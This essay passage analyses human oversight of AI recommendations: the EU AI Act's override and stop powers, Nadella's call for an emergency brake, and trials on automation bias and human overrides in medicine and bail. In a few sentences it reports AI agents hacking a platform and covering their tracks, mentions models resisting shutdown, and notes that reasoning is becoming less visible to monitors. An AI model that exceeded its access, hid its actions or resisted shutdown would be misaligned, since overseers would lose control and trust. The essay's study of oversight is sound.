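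One objection is that people use the powers they have, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about clinicians who can overrule formulas. With a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the broad reviewer would add a net 93 errors per 1,000 cases, however carefully the hospital had worded its rule. So keeping the power is compatible with a narrow rule for its use only if people follow the rule. If they don't, the hospital may have to give the power to someone else, such as a senior pharmacist. That would preserve accountability and the ability to stop a compromised system, but plainly absurd doses would take longer to correct.

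### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a power of this kind into law. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, and the safeguards should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

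The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
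- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The triage nurse could disregard the two-hour rating before it took effect, or reverse it after the man had gone to the waiting room. Stopping the system would affect everyone in the department. If it also erased the queue, nobody would know who had been waiting longest or who was most ill. The words "safe state" are presumably meant to prevent that sort of result.

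The article sets no standard of proof for overriding, so the nurse does not have to be 75 per cent sure or to have found a clear mistake. It also doesn't specify when she should override. A hospital could probably comply while instructing staff to override only clear mistakes, as long as they were still able to override in other cases. If it disciplined everyone who pressed the button, staff would not have that power in practice.

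The article's treatment of automation bias is rather thin. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it, and experiments are needed to find out whether warnings help. The article also mentions only the danger of relying on a system too much, and not the danger of false objections, which caused most of the damage in the broad reviewer's case.

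A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one reviewer's doubt is enough to block action. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only 4 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people comparing the same similar faces are likely to make the same mistake. The law also allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

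The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The hospital's antibiotic system would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

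### Stopping a system in the middle of a task

The owner of a system may want to stop it altogether rather than override a single decision. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. Such employees can do damage without malice, by making mistakes or falling under someone else's control, so companies limit their access and record what they do.

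Nadella wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." Raz's normal justification thesis seems to do the opposite, because it derives authority from better judgement. But Raz also required people to be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Nadella's argument rests largely on what people don't know. In his post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he points out that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Someone who could trace it might have less need for the power to override the model.

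Nadella also thinks it is a mistake simply to accept or reject what a model recommends. The objection makes most sense for systems that act by themselves. Suppose the hospital's system orders drugs, books tests and sends instructions to the pharmacy. If the clinician sees only a summary at the end, the patient may already have had the drug by the time she rejects it. She needs to be able to see the steps and interrupt them. But interrupting can also be dangerous if the system has stopped one infusion and not yet started the next.

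A month earlier, Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). A model that finished its task by breaking the rules would therefore have failed. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the company would use the code in training after a six-week consultation.

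A code like this can't be the only protection. The company most needs to be able to shut a model down when training has failed, but a model that hasn't learned to accept shutdown might resist it. This is a good reason for Nadella's demand that the controls sit outside the model. But external controls can also fail against a capable system. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, which Suleyman called a warning shot. So there is a case for having both the code and external controls.

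In November, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office describes the first of his four guardrails as AI doing what people want, and people being able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. A stop button only lets them step in. Much of the concern in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a committee transcript published by Byrne (2026), is about AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement, which is a very different situation from a nurse changing a triage rating. A government could keep control in Burnham's sense by deciding which systems may run and within what limits, while hospital staff followed nearly every recommendation they received.

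### Overseers in name only

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. An agency that could not have defended a system acting alone can weaken objections by adding an official who approves its output.

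A defender of the power to override can accept the first flaw. Even if officials are bad at finding errors, the man who lost his benefit still needs someone who can restore it, and the owner of a compromised system must still be able to stop it. Neither use requires an official to check every case well.

The second flaw is more serious for this view because it concerns accountability itself. If an official approves hundreds of decisions a day and has no time to read them, the claimant can complain to a named person, but nobody has considered the decision. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that any proposed oversight would work, and to submit both to democratic review before they adopt the system. He doesn't conclude that they should let the algorithm decide. Agencies could meet these demands and keep a permanent power to override, but they couldn't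 use that power as the argument for adopting the system. How far Article 14 escapes his criticism will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that overseers notice errors, or accept a button and a training course as sufficient.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human overseers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little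 practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing situation.

Her argument shows why having the power to override should not settle who takes the blame. The pilots formally had full power over the aircraft but little opportunity to use it well. A clinician with an override button and ten seconds per patient is in a similar position. Some overseers are still at fault, and Elish can accept this. A clinician who approves a 3,500 mg dose of gentamicin shouldn't be able to blame the software, because she could have seen the error in the time she had. But it would be unfair to blame her for the error in the bedridden patient's dose, which she could not have seen in that time.

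Another reply is to give overseers what they need to do the job. The AI Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that expected its staff to find hidden errors in ten seconds a case would then bear some of the fault.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Courts may not divide blame so carefully. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would do it. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommends either standard or non-standard care and a doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version, and the participants judged the doctor's liability.

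When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice fared better than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Participants seem to have favoured doctors both for giving standard care and for following the system, and a doctor who received non-standard advice could do only one of these.

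This is somewhat surprising, because malpractice law has traditionally protected doctors who do what other doctors do. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell clinicians to reject any unusual recommendation, even from a system that is usually right. Clinicians who followed that advice would override too often, and they would reject the recommendations that might reflect something doctors don't know. The experiment suggests that jurors would give clinicians less reason to reject these recommendations than the lawyer supposes.

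A later experiment points to the opposite danger. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had detected it, and about 50 per cent if the system had also missed it. Fewer sided with the patient after learning how often the system's alarms were false.

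Jurors have some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct warning, since the warning was evidence. But they see only the warning that turned out to be right. If nine in ten of the system's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses most of them may be doing her job well, but jurors won't hear from the patients she spared a needless scan. She can protect herself by ordering a scan after every alarm, but then she will override the system too rarely.

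Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most claims also never reach a jury. The results may still affect doctors, who act on what they expect a jury to do.

The effect on a clinician's decisions can be large even if she cares only a little about blame. Suppose first that she cares about nothing else. Let *B* be the blame she expects for wrongly overriding a correct recommendation, *C* the blame for following a wrong one, and *p* the chance that the recommendation is wrong. If her alternative is right whenever the system is wrong, she will override when

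*p·C > (1 − p)·B*, or *p > B / (B + C)*.

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it would harm the patient equally, a clinician ought to override once she thinks the system is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. But if she cares only about blame, and people would blame her three times as much for wrongly overriding as for wrongly following, she will wait until she is 75 per cent sure. If they would blame her three times as much for wrongly following, she will override at 25 per cent. A clinician who also cares about her patient will have a threshold between 50 per cent and the one that blame alone would give, and may think she is only being careful.

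A hospital can reduce this pressure by judging staff on whether they followed its override rule given the evidence they had, whatever happened to the patient. It can't make a jury do the same, but its lawyers can show the jury the rule and the system's rate of false alarms. In the radiology experiment, such information made people more lenient.

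## Can people recognise AI errors without checking everything?

Every policy for overriding AI recommendations depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. The clinician has to read the 3,500 mg dose before she can reject it, and a confidence threshold doesn't help her if nothing raises her doubts. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 mentions, and found that people often follow wrong advice. But people could spot most of the errors in these experiments only by working through the case, so the results are weaker evidence about clear mistakes in Raz's sense.

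### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

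Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. So they didn't follow ChatGPT blindly, but they did much worse than they would have with sound advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors received it.

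A wrong diagnosis is seldom a clear mistake, because a doctor usually has to compare the symptoms with several diseases to see that the diagnosis doesn't fit. The trial therefore tested whether doctors did that reasoning themselves and, at the same time, whether they trusted their conclusion.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured separately how often doctors rejected wrong AI advice and how often they accepted correct advice. The study had 46 doctors from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions, first alone and then again after seeing the answer of a system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept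 the right answer 31 times (65 per cent). In the 171 decisions where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 110 times (64 per cent).

In those 48 decisions, the doctors had already worked out the right answer, but they still gave it up a third of the time. Switching wasn't obviously foolish, because when exactly one of the two was right, it was CORA in 171 of 219 decisions. A doctor who knew only that record should have switched every time, which is Raz's argument for complete deference. To do better, the doctors needed some way to tell the 48 decisions where they were right from the 171 where CORA was.

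### Signs that are cheap to check

CORA's citations gave doctors a sign of whether its answers were right, and checking whether a passage supports an answer takes less work than reaching a diagnosis. Most of the questions had three raters. When at least two of them thought a passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they found no support. Doctors responded well when support was missing. If they found no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 decisions.

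When participants thought a passage supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease or drug can appear to support a wrong answer, even though it cannot establish it. Checking the passages therefore exposed some errors but made others more convincing. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not vary the citations, other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

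A warning from outside the system also seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted, clinically significant errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. So the other doctors could have caught at least some of the errors they missed if a warning had shown them where to look.

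An earlier study found much less benefit from showing people a sign of AI error that should have been easy to read. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), showed 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI, and the biased predictions alone lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, these parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians could in principle have rejected the predictions without making their own diagnosis. But with heat maps, the biased predictions still lowered accuracy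 by 9.1 points, and the small improvement may have been due to chance.

The classic experiment on automation bias comes closer to testing clear mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right and told them when to act. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3 per cent. When the aid told students to do something wrong, about 65 per cent of their responses followed it, even though they could have seen the error just by looking at other gauges, which they knew were completely reliable.

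Trained professionals may do better when the evidence is in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. A doctor who knows the rhythm can often check the label against the trace in a few seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This gives some support for treating clear mistakes separately, since they are the easiest to verify.

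But a mistake that is clear in Raz's sense can still get through if nobody checks for it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Any lawyer could have discovered this by looking the cases up, without assessing the legal arguments.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. Call workers decided whether to investigate. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs,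 in many cases zeros in place of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the hotline workers' decisions. The workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, so the hotline workers were not just being cautious.

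These results are encouraging about human judgement, but the workers had not recognised any clear mistakes. The tool showed only a score, not its inputs, so a wrong score looked like any other. The workers listened to the call, read the family's records, which were still correct, and reached their own view, as the broad reviewer does. If the screen had shown "previous referrals: 0" next to a file full of referrals, the fault would have been obvious, and the county might have found it sooner. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is possible, but also suggest that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the files.

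The workers also set aside many correct labels. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases and 34 per cent of all labelled cases, so their behaviour did not differ much between the two. Some of these decisions were not objections to the score, because the county could investigate only a limited number of families and risk was one of several considerations.

### Do people also object to correct outputs?

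Someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false objections. Few researchers report both rates, but both can be calculated for some studies.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) with 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist could find these errors only by reading the mammogram herself.

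| | Ended up right when the AI was wrong | Ended up wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | about 62% | 9.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The first row assumes that both groups did equally well on the sound cases, and some of those doctors may not have consulted ChatGPT at all. The second row has a lower catch rate than the 65 per cent above because it includes the 44 decisions in which the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, none of which ended in a right answer. The doctors were right at first on 73 per cent of the questions that CORA got right but only 52 per cent of those it got wrong, so people and systems tend to fail on the same hard cases. That makes people less useful as a check than they would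 be if their errors were unrelated to the system's.

The inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they departed from right ones, so their disagreement was almost no evidence that a suggestion was wrong. The very experienced ones were about two and a half times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to depart from a right one. This shows skill, but a system would still have to be wrong fairly often before their overrides did more good than harm. Both rates should be much better when the mistake is clear. But none of these experiments included an error as obvious as a 3,500 mg dose, and it would be valuable to know how many clinicians sign for one when they are busy.

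### Why people miss rare errors

Errors were also very common in these experiments, affecting half of the flawed recommendations in the trials by Qazi and colleagues and 30 per cent of the last 40 mammograms. Someone who meets an error in every second or third case has much more reason to keep looking than someone using a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013),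 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in radiologists. They added mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, compared with 12 per cent when half of the mammograms they read showed cancer.

Part of the reason is that people demand stronger evidence for something they think unlikely, which is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer objects to 84 per cent of wrong recommendations and 16 per cent of right ones. If she raises her standard, she might object to 50 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the right ones. (These rates assume that apparent oddness is normally distributed for both right and wrong recommendations, that wrong ones are two standard deviations odder on average, and that she raises her standard by one standard deviation.) In 1,000 recommendations with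 50 errors, she would find 42 errors and make 152 false objections under the lower standard, compared with 25 errors and 19 false objections under the higher one. The higher standard is probably better, even though it misses more errors.

People also stop looking sooner, which does no good. This affects clear mistakes as much as any others, because someone who hasn't read a dose can't notice that it is absurd. Suppose a clinician reads 20 recommendations a day and a fifth of the system's errors are absurd. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she will see an absurd error about every five working days. At 1 per cent, she will see one about every five weeks, with about 500 reasonable recommendations in between. The narrow reviewer would therefore probably catch less than 20 per cent of errors as they became rarer.

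Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on labelling medical images, points out that people who see the same low rate of abnormal cases all lean towards answering "normal", so pooling their answers doesn't cancel their mistakes. Paying people to stay alert could also become expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites Bastani and Cachon as showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

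### Whether relying on AI erodes skill

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to assess cases before the county introduced risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started the job afterwards would have done as well. A clinician knows from prescribing gentamicin that 3,500 mg is an absurd dose, but someone who has only approved a system's doses might not.

The most cited study on this point is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma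 in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

The fall is worrying, but nobody randomised the patients, and those who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Each period also lasted only about three months. Doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies would have had to lose skill very quickly, so they may instead have been paying less attention.

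A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent after. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last figure was not clearly different from the first.

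The Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors. At the pessimistic end, their odds of finding a growth could have fallen by 24 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent in the Polish data. A smaller loss remains possible, and the two teams counted slightly different things. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the final phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with the software did better later, though they studied only six doctors.

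So it is uncertain whether a few months of AI assistance damages a skill doctors already have. None of these studies covers a decade of use, or doctors who never learned to work without the software. They also concern finding growths, which the doctors kept doing by eye while the software ran. A clinician who approves recommended doses may stop calculating doses altogether, which could well harm her ability more.

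### Errors that leave little to see

Better systems may also make errors that are harder to recognise, as well as rarer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI to do safety research, gives two reasons. AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers have learned to look for. And developers often train models on human approval, which rewards output that looks right to the person judging it. This training removes absurd errors first, because those are the ones people notice, and can leave plausible ones. For the bedridden patient, it would probably remove the 3,500 mg error but leave the 350 mg one.

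People already find it hard to check systems that carry out long tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants using an ordinary display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A hospital that judged the new display by whether staff liked it might easily conclude, wrongly, that it had made their checks more accurate.

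People can look for signs of error in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 paper, suggests that seeing this reasoning can help. In the experiment, radiologists received advice from GPT-4 with its errors left in. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary. A doctor who sees from the reasoning that a model misread the patient's age can reject its conclusion without making the diagnosis herself.

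A model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence of its errors. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Both groups were mainly concerned with catching AI agents that misbehave, often by having another model read their reasoning, but the trend also matters to clinicians. If a system can choose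 a dose without writing out its reasoning, the accompanying explanation may omit the step that went wrong.

Omissions are harder still to spot, because the output may show no sign of them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, discusses using AI to search the video evidence in criminal cases, where there may now be a dozen streams from different angles instead of a single dashboard recording. If the system overlooks a few decisive seconds, its summary will read like any other. To find the omission, the lawyer would have to watch the hours of footage she was using the system to avoid.

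## Do human overrides improve results?

The harm from overriding correct recommendations can outweigh the benefit of catching errors, so to find out whether overrides help, researchers have to compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone. Many studies compare them only with decisions people make without AI. People with AI can easily outperform people without it even when their overrides make the results worse than the system's own.

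In a study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 doctors answered 70.8 per cent of the questions about skin conditions correctly by themselves and 82.6 per cent after seeing CORA's answers. CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

The published counts also show how their overrides fell short of the override condition. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so its error rate, *e*, was 12.5 per cent. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, which makes *d·c* 33.7 per cent. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *f* was 10.4 per cent. Overriding pays only if

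*d·c / f > (1 − e) / e*.

The left side is about 3.2 and the right side is 7. The average gain per decision was

0.125 × 0.337 − 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ −0.049,

a loss of 4.9 percentage points, or 36 right answers. In six of the 67 spoiled decisions, the doctor had first agreed with CORA's right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Leaving those out, the doctors still spoiled 61 answers and fixed 31.

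The doctors worked from written questions, so they could not examine a patient or learn anything that CORA had not seen. This put them at a disadvantage, because having extra information is often the best reason to override. But every question had a known answer and the doctors' only goal was to find it, so the scoring is unusually clear.

### People working with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

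AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the shortfall shrank to a fifth of a standard deviation when the researchers left out the most unusual ones. Some of the shortfall also comes from causes other than bad overrides. Someone who asks a model a poor question may never see the answer the model would have given alone, and someone who is better than the model may do worse by following it.

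An earlier review by the same team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), helps to separate these cases, though it covered mostly older systems that sort or predict. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) groups the review's results by whether people or the AI did better alone. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it. If so, people will become worse at choosing when to override AI systems as those systems overtake them.

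Randomised trials with doctors are less decisive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. In a second trial by the same group, GPT-4 helped doctors manage patients' care, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that they were better than the AI. These trials give no good evidence that the doctors' overrides helped, though they don't prove that the overrides did harm.

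There are counterexamples. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also did much better with a small, weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, than without help, and the large gap between the two models shrank when people worked with them. The paper links these gains to active questioning and error-checking. Someone who can question a model may get a better answer from it, but a clinician who reads a finished recommendation can only accept or reject it. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models, so its users had more errors to find.

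People can also improve accuracy without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two made different kinds of error. In a pool, no single doctor can reject the AI's answer. So doctors may know something useful that the AI does not, and still lose accuracy when each decides alone what to do with the AI's answer.

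### Judges and bail

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city where an algorithm advised whether to release people before trial. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

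A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. To control for leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 90 of 100 defendants, they asked whether fewer defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if she had instead released the 90 with the lowest risk scores.

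The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 90 defendants, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. To do this, they relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose three judges see defendants below a certain risk score. The first releases 70 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of those released misbehave. The second releases 80 per cent, and 22 per cent misbehave. The third releases 90 per cent, and 24 per cent misbehave. Since all three see similar defendants, a judge who released everyone would probably find that about 26 per cent misbehaved.

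The findings depend heavily on this step. The researchers estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had simply assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, that share could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70 per cent of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin.

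The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and politics, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release was charged with a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

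The better judges had found something like Meehl's broken leg, a fact that justifies overriding a formula's prediction. The other judges had access to the same files but saw such exceptions where there were none.

Scoring overrides this way requires agreement on the purpose of the decision. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. A judge who released a mother to keep her children out of care would have been pursuing a goal that the algorithm did not account for, but the law did not allow judges to consider it either.

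Judges may pursue several aims when sentencing, so counting later offences cannot settle whether an override was right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that in Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the offender's age, marital status, employment and race predicted judges' departures from algorithmic sentencing advice. Mercy towards a young offender may be a legitimate aim that a risk score leaves out, but it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would explain longer sentences for black offenders.

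### Hiring, X-rays and investment advice

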